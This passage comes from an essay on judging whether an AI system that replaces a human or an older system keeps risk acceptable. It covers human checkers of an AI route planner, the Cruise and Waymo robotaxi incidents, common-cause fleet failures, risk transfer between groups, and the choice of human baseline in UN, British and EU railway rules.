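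The checker would have to catch at least 80% of the AI's errors to keep the risk from rising. If the checker can catch at most 60%, the AI must make no more than 0.5 errors per 1,000 plans, a quarter of the person's rate. Both figures assume that the AI's wrong plans do as much harm on average as the person's.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, grades the risk of an AI system by how badly a failure could affect the plant's safety functions and whether monitors or people would notice it. The risk is low if the effect is minor and they would notice the failure, high if the effect is significant and they would not, and medium otherwise.

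This grading leaves out how often failures happen. Adelard explains that the frequency may be hard to determine for AI algorithms, for example when failures occur on inputs unlike the training data. That is a serious difficulty for a replacement argument in Case B, which depends on the frequency. In Case A, an operator who cannot estimate the frequency can still rely on the ceiling on harm.

### Why the checker may catch fewer errors

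People tend to accept an automated system's proposals with too little scrutiny, which is called automation bias. Habli and colleagues observe that people who automate part of a task often rely on human oversight as a central way of reducing risk. If the checker relaxes because the computer is usually right, improving the AI weakens that safeguard.

But even a checker who doesn't relax may miss more errors, because the AI's errors look different from a person's. A tired person might send a truck to the wrong gate, which a colleague who knows the site would spot at once. The AI might produce a tidy, well-explained plan that overlooks a crane lift. Adelard classes such plausible but wrong outputs as undetectable. It warns that they may go unnoticed until problems appear in other parts of the plant, and that one cannot assume an operator will step in.

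Good plans can look wrong too, because an AI system may reach its goal in a way that no person would have chosen. Adelard notes that the first steps of an excellent plan may be impossible to tell from a failure. A checker who questions ten odd routes and learns that all ten were fine has a reason to accept the eleventh without questioning it.

The checker's skill may also fade. Adelard thinks people who answer for an AI system's output need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves. On many sites the checkers probably learned by planning routes, and once the AI does all the planning, new checkers will not get that practice. A detection rate measured in the first month could therefore overstate how many errors checkers will catch in the fifth year.

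Human supervision may work better for route planning than for some other tasks. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cars in which a person and the system share control may be riskier than more autonomous ones, because supervising the system and taking over from it are difficult. A driver may have only seconds to notice and correct the system's mistake, whereas someone checking a route plan can take ten minutes and keep the truck where it is if they are unsure.

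The 60% in the example is a guess. Adelard lists operators' over-reliance on AI outputs among the subjects that still need research, so a site should not expect to find a suitable figure in a handbook. It can instead measure how often its own checker catches errors. If the site makes 10,000 plans a year, the AI produces only about ten errors, so waiting for 50 real ones would take about five years. The site could instead mix 50 deliberately wrong plans into the ordinary ones over several months, and stop any that the checker approves from reaching a driver. If the checker catches 30 of the 50, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 72%. Even the upper end is below the 80% that the comparison requires, so the replacement argument fails.

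Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the AI makes, and nobody knows all of those in advance. A checker who finds 30 errors in a few months will probably also look harder than one who finds six in a year. Both problems tend to make the checker look better than they are, so a bad result is more convincing than a good one. The site should also test the 90% figure in the same way, by planting typical human mistakes, because the figure for the old checker may be as much of a guess as the figure for the new one.

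### The work that nobody wrote down

The AI planner's true error rate may also be higher than 1 in 1,000, because a test covers only the part of the job that somebody has described. McDermid and colleagues observe that people are good at pursuing goals that nobody has fully defined, such as driving from York to London, and "fill in" the details on the way. Developers who automate the task transfer those decisions to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of the world.

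The human planner on the waste site may notice on her way to work that contractors have dug up the road by the store. She may know that a driver started last week and shouldn't drive the steep road yet. She may refuse when a manager asks her to move a load before a storm arrives. None of this is in her job description, so it is unlikely to be in the requirements for the software that replaces her.

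McDermid and colleagues separate two kinds of safety analysis that help to classify this informal work. One covers errors in a system's picture of its surroundings, and the other covers decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The roadworks are a problem of the first kind, which a reliable feed of road closures might solve. The manager's request is a problem of the second kind, because an AI planner whose job is to produce routes could have a perfect map and still find the best available route for a load that should not move at all.

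Lost refusals, where the AI carries out an unsafe request that a person would have sent back, can outnumber ordinary errors. Suppose that 4 requests in 1,000 are unsafe as written and the person sends all of them back. Her 2 errors per 1,000 come from other requests. The AI carries out the 4 unsafe requests and makes 1 error of its own, for a total of 5 wrong plans. If the checker still catches 60% of them, 2 per 1,000 reach a driver, ten times as many as with the person.

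A developer could easily miss this, because test cases naturally come from the log of completed trips, and a request that the planner refused never became a trip. Tested on the log, the AI would make its 1 error per 1,000 and appear twice as good as the person. The log also covers mostly ordinary days. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* makes a similar point about medicine, where clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may be the wrong benchmark for new or unforeseen situations.

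The operator therefore has to look for the informal work before the person leaves. Someone could sit with her for a few weeks and ask the drivers and gatekeepers what they ring her about. The site could also run the AI planner alongside her for a while without using its plans, then check what the AI did with every request that she delayed, changed or refused.

Once the operator has a list, it can give some of the work to other people and build some of it into the software. For instance, a gatekeeper could report roadworks, and the checker could be given clear authority to refuse a trip. McDermid and colleagues recommend analysing how a design divides functions between people and the system, rather than relying on labels for its level of autonomy. Any work left unassigned belongs in the comparison as an additional type of failure.

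A system can fail to perform a duty even when that duty is written down. McDermid and colleagues say that the safety concept for a driverless car would require it to give way to emergency services, but that recent events show cars don't always do so. The site would still have to test whether its planner holds a truck back when a fire engine needs the road.

### Three times as many plans

Suppose the site does find all the informal work and gives it to somebody, so that the original error rates hold. The AI planner can produce a route in seconds, and the site may start to use it more. Adelard lists this as a benefit of large-scale automation, since tasks that used to take an operator a long time can happen more often. The invented site made 10,000 plans a year with the person and makes 30,000 with the AI:

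| Planner | Plans a year | Wrong plans | Caught by the checker | Reach a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| AI, same use | 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| AI, three times the use | 30,000 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

If each wrong plan that reaches a driver does the same harm on average, the yearly risk is six times the original. The site makes three times as many plans, the AI errs half as often per plan, and the checker misses four times as large a share of the errors, which gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6. To bring the number of wrong plans reaching drivers back to 2 a year, the AI would have to make no more than one error in 6,000 plans, or the checker would have to catch more than 93% of its errors.

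The calculation uses a detection rate of 60% even after the checker's work triples, which is optimistic. If each check takes six minutes, checking 10,000 plans takes 1,000 hours a year and checking 30,000 takes 3,000, which is more than one person can work. A site that doesn't hire another checker has to shorten the checks. If the detection rate then falls to 40%, 18 wrong plans reach a driver and the yearly risk is nine times the original.

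The site may eventually stop checking every plan. Adelard says that having a human approve all decisions, or only the key ones, may not suit systems that decide rapidly or process large volumes of data. A supervisor can instead watch the system and step in when something seems wrong. With highly autonomous systems, oversight may be limited to reading logs and making periodic checks. On the waste site, staff would then discover a bad route only after the truck had driven it.

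Harm can rise more slowly than the number of trips if each vehicle carries less. Adelard suggests that several small autonomous vehicles could replace a large one with a human driver, which would reduce the harm from any single crash. If the waste site makes three times as many trips because each truck carries a third of the old load, and harm is proportional to load, the 12 wrong plans do as much harm as 4 would have done with the old load. The risk is then twice the original instead of six times. Adelard adds that such benefits depend on the AI systems failing independently, which copies of the same software may not do.

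The site might also use the extra trips to empty an old, leaking store years earlier. This could well justify a higher transport risk, but only through an argument from benefits.

### Refusing to plan, and checking instead of planning

The operator can change the design so that less depends on the checker. Adelard notes that developers can tune many AI systems towards errors that are safe or easy to recover from, for example by making a face recognition system at a door more likely to refuse entry. A route planner could return any unusual request to a person. This helps with requests that the AI can recognise as unusual, such as a new type of container, but not with a dangerous request that looks ordinary. The site also cannot simply set a threshold on the AI's own confidence score, because Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities.

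The site could also keep the human planner and use the AI as an additional check. Adelard describes an AI system that raises an alert when it disagrees with the operator, who makes the final decision. Suppose the AI flags half of the wrong plans that the human checker misses. The planner still makes 2 errors per 1,000 plans and the checker still misses 0.2 of them, but the AI reduces that to 0.1, half the original risk. The site also keeps a planner who notices roadworks and refuses bad requests.

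Automation bias can cancel out this gain as well. If the human checker relies on the AI and catches only 80% of errors, 0.4 per 1,000 get past the checker and 0.2 get past the AI, which is the rate the site started with. The person can still plan only a limited number of routes a day, so the arrangement does little for a site that wanted AI to move waste faster.

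## Failures that a lower total rate can hide

A lower total failure rate can hide added risk, even if exposure and safeguards stay the same. The AI system may fail in ways that the person it replaces never did, many copies of it may fail at once, or its failures may hurt people who used to be safer.

### New kinds of failure

In September 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and appeared to have a good safety record. The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2023) had just estimated how often human ride-hail drivers crash in the driving conditions Cruise was first aiming for. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* compared the company's cars with those drivers and estimated that the cars had 65% fewer collisions, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk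 of injury.

UMTRI announced its study on 27 September. Five days later, one of Cruise's cars dragged a woman along the street. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one about how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other about what the car did.

The woman was crossing against the signal at about 9:30 p.m. when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

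Exponent traces this second movement to the software's estimate of where the impact had been. The software kept the car still after some collisions and moved it out of traffic after others. It estimated the location of the impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software registered a side collision, and its response to those was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the software's map had the edge of that lane wrong. The car stopped for good only after its sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others.

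Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a hazard analysis that covered only the effects of broken parts would have missed it.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking. In a count of collisions, the crash is one collision that a human would probably also have had, and the dragging adds nothing to the total.

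In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the first impact. He points out that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second after she landed. He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a very capable robot to an immature one to a reasonable human driver. A replacement argument has to compare the car with a human driver throughout, which makes the first impact look better and the dragging look worse.

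Human drivers sometimes flee after a collision, as the Nissan's driver did. A list of human hazards could well include this, but the usual precautions against it, such as criminal penalties, don't prevent software from misjudging where a car was hit.

The failure was also too rare to show up reliably in a safety record. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. If such collisions happen at random at the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%. The cars would probably have driven that far without one, even though all 950 units running the software had the defect. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive justified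 keeping the fleet on the road after the crash by calling it extremely rare and pointing to the cars' overall safety record. That record may have been as good as he believed, but it contained almost no information about how the cars would behave with a person underneath them.

A new type of failure does not always defeat a replacement argument. If Cruise's cars really did avoid three-quarters of the collisions that might injure someone, that could outweigh dragging one pedestrian in 10 million miles. But the comparison can include only failures that someone has already thought of.

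### Looking for hazards again

The remedy is a fresh hazard analysis that starts from what the new system can do rather than from the predecessor's accidents. For the pull-over manoeuvre, the analyst would ask whom it could hurt and what happens if the software is wrong about the impact, the map or the people nearby. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who may be under the car.

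The analyst also has to ask what the driver used to do after a crash, since a driver can get out and look, and can call an ambulance. These duties are easy to leave off the list, like the route planner's unwritten work. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services, although remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds. A bystander called them instead.

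This analysis takes a lot of work and has no obvious end. According to Adelard's report for ONR, AI components can fail in different ways from conventional ones, which makes their failures harder to analyse. Problems can also combine, as the misjudged impact and the wrong map did in the dragging, and a list of just 20 things that can go wrong contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Analysts may think of the right scenario but dismiss it as far-fetched. Koopman quotes Cruise staff using the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through an impact like this one.

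Restricting the system to behaviour that engineers know is safe takes less foresight, and Adelard says it may be necessary. A rule that the car stays put after any collision until a person has checked would have prevented the dragging, even if nobody had imagined how it could happen. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

But restrictions have drawbacks too, because a stationary car blocks the road. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its car to pull over so readily partly because people had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. He still thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision. That is probably right for one car, but a whole fleet that stops to wait for a person can cause a different problem.

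### Copies that fail together

When many people do the same job, they mostly make mistakes at different times. Copies of one AI system share software, maps and often support staff, so a single cause can stop many of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The average failure rate gives little information about whether failures happen together, as an invented example shows. Three fleets have 1,000 driverless cars each, and in every fleet a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour. In fleet A, the stalls are unrelated. In fleet B, every stall comes from a shared fault that stops all the cars together. In fleet C, 99% of each car's risk is unrelated to the other cars and 1% comes from a shared fault.

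| Fleet | Average stalls an hour | Chance that at least 100 cars stall in the same hour | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unrelated stalls | 1 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ | Effectively never |
| B: shared fault only | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About every six weeks |
| C: 1% shared | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | About every 11 years |

All three fleets have the same failure rate. Fleet C is the most worrying in practice, because its operator could collect ten years of data that look just like fleet A's. The harm from each failure also depends on how many other cars have failed at the same time. A fire engine can drive around one stalled car, but a hundred of them might block every route to the fire.

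Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that cars froze in the middle of rides and that the power failures affected 130,000 customers at one point. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced a halt to its service shortly after 7 p.m. and had its fleet back on the roads by the next afternoon.

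According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would occasionally request confirmation before going ahead. With so many signals out, these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

So by Waymo's account, the shared weakness was the capacity to answer requests, not the driving itself. Suppose five staff members each need 30 seconds to answer a request. On an ordinary day, a car gets its answer in 30 seconds. If 100 cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Each request is sensible, and a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the delay.

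Waymo is explaining its own failure, and it doesn't say how many cars stalled or for how long. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and emphasises the danger of cars losing contact with their remote support staff. Lost contact would also be a common cause, but it would need a different fix, because extra staff can't help a car that can't reach them.

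Human drivers don't fail independently either. Ice or fog can cause many of them to crash on the same morning, and in the power cut they were stuck in the same gridlock, which Waymo attributes mainly to the outage. The fair comparison is therefore with a fleet that has some common causes of failure, not with fleet A. However, human drivers at a traffic light without power don't all depend on a reply from the same office.

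A crash rate would miss most of this, because it doesn't count cars that stall without hitting anything. The rate might even fall, since stationary cars rarely hit anyone. The 7,000 crossings are a lot of experience with dark signals, but they all come from one day, so they provide little evidence about how often an outage will overwhelm the system. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages.

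### Limiting how many can fail at once

One remedy is to limit how many copies can fail in the same place. A city could cap the number of driverless cars in each district so that emergency vehicles could still get through if they all stopped. Axios warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could freeze hundreds of robotaxis at once, so the cap should be set for those situations. The drawback is that some trips would go back to human drivers. If human drivers crash more often than driverless cars, the cap would cause some extra crashes every week in order to avoid a rare disaster.

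A city could also divide the trips between companies with different software. If two companies run 500 cars each, a fault in one company's software stops at most 500. If each company's software has faults as often as the single one did, big stalls happen twice as often at half the size, so the average number of stalled cars stays the same. This is still an improvement if doubling the number of stalled cars more than doubles the harm, but it requires two safety cases instead of one, and it doesn't help much if both companies' cars stop in the same power cut.

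Waymo removed part of the cause instead. It announced an update that gives all its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should shorten the queue. However, the confirmation requests were a safeguard, which Waymo says it introduced out of caution in its early deployment. Cars that request confirmation less often may make more mistakes that a person would have caught. The update also changes every car at once, so any error in it is another common cause of failure. An operator can limit this risk by updating a tenth of the fleet first, but the rest then keep the old problem for longer.

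The operator also has to plan for the fleet as a whole. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others. Clearing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. A safety case could include a simulated outage in which all the cars need help at once, and the operator could employ enough staff to handle one, though most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

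### When the total falls and somebody's risk rises

A car that stops to ask for help may protect its passengers and the people directly in front of it but harm a patient in an ambulance three streets away. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives this as an example of a risk hot spot, a pattern of incidents with something in common. It is also an example of risk transfer, where a change makes one group or situation safer and another more dangerous.

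Koopman illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme thought experiment. In it, all cars in the United States become autonomous, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 are children hit on marked crossings near schools by speeding cars that have run red lights, far more than died this way before.

The same issue arises without AI on England's all-lane-running motorways, where engineers turned the hard shoulder, a strip for emergency stops, into a permanent traffic lane. They also added electronic signs, variable speed limits, and refuge areas at intervals. Smoother traffic can prevent collisions between moving vehicles, but a driver who breaks down and can't reach a refuge may have to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

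In an invented example, 100 people a year were seriously hurt on a stretch of the old motorway, 95 in collisions between moving vehicles and 5 in collisions with a stopped vehicle. On the new road the figures are 70 and 15. The total falls by 15%, but if breakdowns are as common as before, each is now three times as likely to end in a serious injury. A road authority that required only that total casualties not rise would accept this road, but one that also set a limit on casualties from collisions with stopped vehicles would first have to build more refuges or find a quicker way to detect stopped vehicles and close the lane.

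On the motorway, much of the transfer of risk is between situations that the same people may face. Most drivers gain a little safety on every journey and lose some if they break down, so a typical driver may well be better off overall, though someone with an old, unreliable car may not be. Koopman describes a harsher transfer between different people, in which wealthy passengers in robotaxis have no risk of dying while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Those pedestrians gain nothing unless they also ride in the robotaxis. A total can't show that such a transfer has happened, and whether one is ever acceptable is a separate question.

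### Results by hazard and by group

A lower total rate can hide an increase in one hazard or in the risk to one group, so the developer has to report results separately for each serious hazard and each group that the change might affect. Koopman proposes requiring that no identifiable group of road users faces a substantive increase in risk, in addition to requiring that overall harm is no worse. A gain for passengers then could not offset a loss to pedestrians. Some companies already publish part of this information. Waymo, for instance, reports large reductions in injury crashes separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

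The main difficulty with checking each group separately is that it takes much more data. Suppose a trial of driverless cars records 400 injuries, of which 40 are to pedestrians and 4 are to children on foot. If injuries happen at random, the 95% interval for the average number of injuries over that much driving is about 360 to 440 for everyone, 29 to 54 for pedestrians, and 1 to 10 for children. The trial measures the total fairly precisely but gives almost no indication of whether children are safer. To measure the children's rate as precisely as the total, the cars would have to drive 100 times as far, and children would face the unknown risk in the meantime.

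The same thing happens when researchers divide results by place. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. The Austin result could be a real local problem or chance.

Dividing the results into many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 groups that are all exactly as safe as before, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an increase in risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Stricter tests would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real increases. It is better to choose a few groups before the trial, using the hazard analysis to decide who is most likely to be worse off.

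Cruise's recall report fairly precisely describes one such group, pedestrians low on the ground in the car's path. Crash records will never include many of them, so a developer has to use simulations and dummies on a test track to learn how its cars respond to them.

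## Choosing the baseline and measuring the predecessor

On the invented waste site, the human planner got 2 plans in 1,000 wrong. The operator of a real site would have to decide whose errors to count, and then find the error rate. That rate depends on whether the planner is rested or exhausted, and on whether a colleague checks the result.

### One AI planner, four baselines

Suppose several people share the planning. On nine shifts in ten, the planner is rested and gets 2 plans in 1,000 wrong. On the tenth, the planner is exhausted and gets 12 in 1,000 wrong, so the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 per 1,000. The best planner on the site gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A colleague checks every plan these people make and catches 90% of the errors. The AI planner gets 2.5 in 1,000 wrong, and nobody checks its plans.

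| Baseline | Wrong plans per 1,000 | AI planner at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average performer, exhausted shifts included | 3 | Passes |
| Careful and competent performer | 2 | Fails |
| Best available performer | 1 | Fails |
| Average performer with a checker | 0.3 | Fails |

The average fits the replacement argument most literally, because marginal risk compares the AI system with what would otherwise have happened, including exhausted shifts. But it must be the average for the work that the AI takes over. If the AI planner takes only the shifts on which people are rested, errors on those shifts rise from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000, even though the AI is better than the average planner. If it takes only the exhausted shifts, the site's overall rate falls to 2.05, which is lower than if the AI took every shift. A robotaxi company has the same problem, because its cars may replace sober taxi drivers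 or people who would have driven home drunk.

The average also includes risk that nobody agreed to. Nobody at the site decided that planning while exhausted was tolerable, just as a country that bans drink-driving has not accepted the crashes that drunk drivers cause. Some of that risk may also be easy to remove. If a new roster ends the exhausted shifts, the human rate drops to 2 and the AI planner no longer passes.

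A baseline of careful, competent work excludes the exhausted shifts, so it can reject a system that would reduce harm. The AI planner, at 2.5, fails this test but would still prevent one error in six if the roster stayed as it is. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, treats this delay as a real drawback of the stricter baseline in driving. The essay still rejects the average as a sufficient baseline, because it would justify any system that meets it overall, however that system behaves around children. That seems right where people can improve the system within months, but less convincing if the wait lasts many years and drunk drivers keep driving.

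The best performer is a fair baseline only if that person could do all the work, which is rarely possible. The best performer's record is also partly due to luck. If 20 planners all have a true error rate of 3 in 1,000 and each makes 1,000 plans, each has about a 5% chance of making no errors, so on average one of the 20 will have a perfect record.

When people work in teams, the predecessor is the whole team, including its checks. Comparing an AI system with one member of the team makes the AI look better than it should. Applying the same checks to the AI system may not keep the risk as low, because they may catch a smaller share of its errors than of a person's.

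The choice of baseline also affects how a single incident is judged. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. As Changing Lanes explains, the car did well compared with an average driver, who would probably have braked later and hit the child harder. A careful professional, however, would have seen the double-parked cars and the crossing guard and slowed down before any child appeared. If the robotaxi didn't do that, it failed by the professional's standard.

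### The human driver in law

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that licensing automated vehicles is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This is the best-known statement of positive risk balance. Matching human drivers would not satisfy it, but the commission did not specify which human drivers to use as the baseline. Its rules are ethical guidance and aren't binding by themselves.

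UN Regulation 157 is binding, and its baseline is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. In situations where the regulation sets no specific requirement, the system must reduce risk at least as far as "a competent and careful human driver" could, in the wording reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database. The regulation has 57 parties and has been in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). A later series of amendments took effect on 4 January 2023 (United Nations, 2023).

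A test engineer needs something more exact. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the regulation provides two models that separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones in three types of motorway event. One such event is a cut-in, when another car moves into the lane ahead. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, give an early version of the rule. Once the other car is 30 cm inside the lane, the system must avoid hitting it if

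TTC > u/(2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC, the time to collision in seconds, is the gap in metres divided by the closing speed u in metres per second. The rule assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 0.35u metres during the delay and by another u²/(2 × 6) metres during braking. Dividing the total by u gives the right-hand side.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the model driver's reaction time were 0.75 seconds and the braking stayed the same, the threshold would be 15.8 metres. Under the regulation, a collision after a cut-in at 14 metres would then be unpreventable and would not count as a failure.

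Japan had proposed a model of an attentive driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds but brakes harder than the regulation's rule assumes. Ciuffo and colleagues found that the model and the rule gave much the same results in the cut-ins they compared. But they doubted that anyone had properly validated the model or shown that it represented attentive drivers, and they objected that it ignored what better technology could do. A third model, based on keeping safe distances rather than on a human driver, treated more of the cut-ins as preventable. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggested excusing a collision only if both a validated driver model and the safe-distance model would also have crashed.

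Two UN instruments from 2026, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (law firm briefing by Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), extend the human baseline to automated driving more generally. According to UN News (2026), their standard is to match or exceed a competent human driver. A UN forum approved them in June, but that did not make them law everywhere. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it should enter into force around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Canada must pass domestic regulations before it can enforce the framework.

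Regulation 185 uses the competent and careful driver only "as a general concept". The drafters chose to rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, under which manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One manufacturer could model a reference driver while another lists the behaviours of good driving. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but it lets the company under assessment choose between baselines that can give opposite results, so regulators will have to examine that choice as closely as the test data.

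### Britain's two conditions

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The statement must also aim for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The legislation website still lists this section as not yet in force, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement has effect.

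The Department for Transport published the draft statement on 17 June in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, said the consultation would close on 9 September and the statement would go to Parliament the following year. The Department was starting to consider the responses in October, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026).

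Britain's Law Commissions had earlier consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents could not agree on one. The draft sets the first as a minimum. The Department argues that this is already stricter than the average, which includes distracted and drunk drivers, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it.

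The phrase comes from the law on human driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, it is the existing legal benchmark for judging drivers. But courts use it to judge specific instances of driving after they happen. They have never needed to know how often careful drivers crash per million miles, so the law doesn't provide a failure rate.

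The draft therefore relies on behaviours that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and controlling the vehicle. The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer overall. Either step can fail. A car could pass every behavioural test and still have a fault like the one that made Cruise's car drag a pedestrian. And if cheap rides add enough mileage, cars that are safer per mile can still cause more crashes than the driving they replaced. The Act's second condition covers this case, but the problem would show up only after monitoring had collected enough data.

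### What railway law asks of a reference system

European railway law gives a more careful account of when an existing system can serve as a baseline. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, a company making a significant change to the railway can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A reference system has to meet these conditions:

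1. Its use has proved that it has an acceptable level of safety, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country where the change will happen.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It works under similar operational conditions.
4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

If it does, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. If the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that the new system is still at least as safe, or add safety measures for the deviations.

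Few human predecessors would pass this test. The waste site's planners make 10,000 plans a year, so ten years without a release covers 100,000 trips. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with up to 30 releases per million trips, six times the rate the site can accept. The planners' work may well be safe, but their record alone isn't enough to show that.

The requirement that the reference "would still qualify for approval" also excludes the exhausted shifts and a drunk driver, because no regulator would knowingly approve either today. Railway law therefore favours the careful and competent baseline over the average, since an old system may have stayed in service only because nobody had to approve it again.

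Another difficulty is that the human and AI planners may have the same function but different interfaces, so they don't receive the same information. The human hears about roadworks from the gatekeeper, while the AI receives a form with fixed fields. Conditions can also differ, for instance if the human record comes mostly from daytime trips and the AI will also plan night trips. The operator can treat each difference as a deviation and provide separate evidence for it.

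Because the comparison is made one hazard at a time, it covers only what the predecessor could do wrong. People send trucks down bad roads, so their record can serve as a baseline for that hazard. A fault that sends every truck to the same gate at once has no such baseline, so it needs one of the regulation's other two methods.

### Incident records

An incident log, the obvious source for a human failure rate, omits the errors people don't report. Suppose the waste site's log shows 2 wrong plans per 1,000. If staff report 80% of errors, the true rate is 2.5, and if they report 40%, it is 5. An AI planner with 3 errors per 1,000 would fail a comparison with the first rate and easily pass one with the second. If the AI's software records every mistake, comparing its rate with the raw log would be unfair to the AI. The bias can also favor the AI, because people may report a colleague's obvious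 slip but never notice a plausible error by the AI.

The Department for Transport gives similar reasons for leaving a numerical target out of the British draft. Its collision statistics may not include the full range of collisions, and problems with data collection in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. Risk also varies by road type, and for some years trials of automated vehicles will be too small to give statistically significant results.

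Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places on British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This is the right group for the chosen standard, but it is hard to identify in crash records. A report may note that a driver was drunk, but a driver who was looking at a phone has an incentive not to admit it. An analyst also needs the total number of miles that careful people drove, including trips without a crash.

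Old records can make the baseline too easy to meet. The ETSC, a European road safety organisation, warned against using decades-old national figures to decide how safe an automated parking service must be. If human driving has become safer since then, a system could match the old figures and still be less safe than today's drivers. The ETSC wanted the criteria to use recent data from the same kind of place and service, and to require better safety than current performance.

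Serious accidents are better recorded but rarer, so their rate fluctuates from year to year. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal collisions involving a passenger car varied from 591 million to 782 million kilometres across a few recent years. A system with one fatal collision per 700 million kilometres would have had a lower rate than human drivers in the worst year but a higher rate than in the best. Averaging over several years reduces chance variation, but it also includes older and possibly less safe driving in the baseline.

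### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a complete record lacks some outcomes, such as what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision-maker's choices determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

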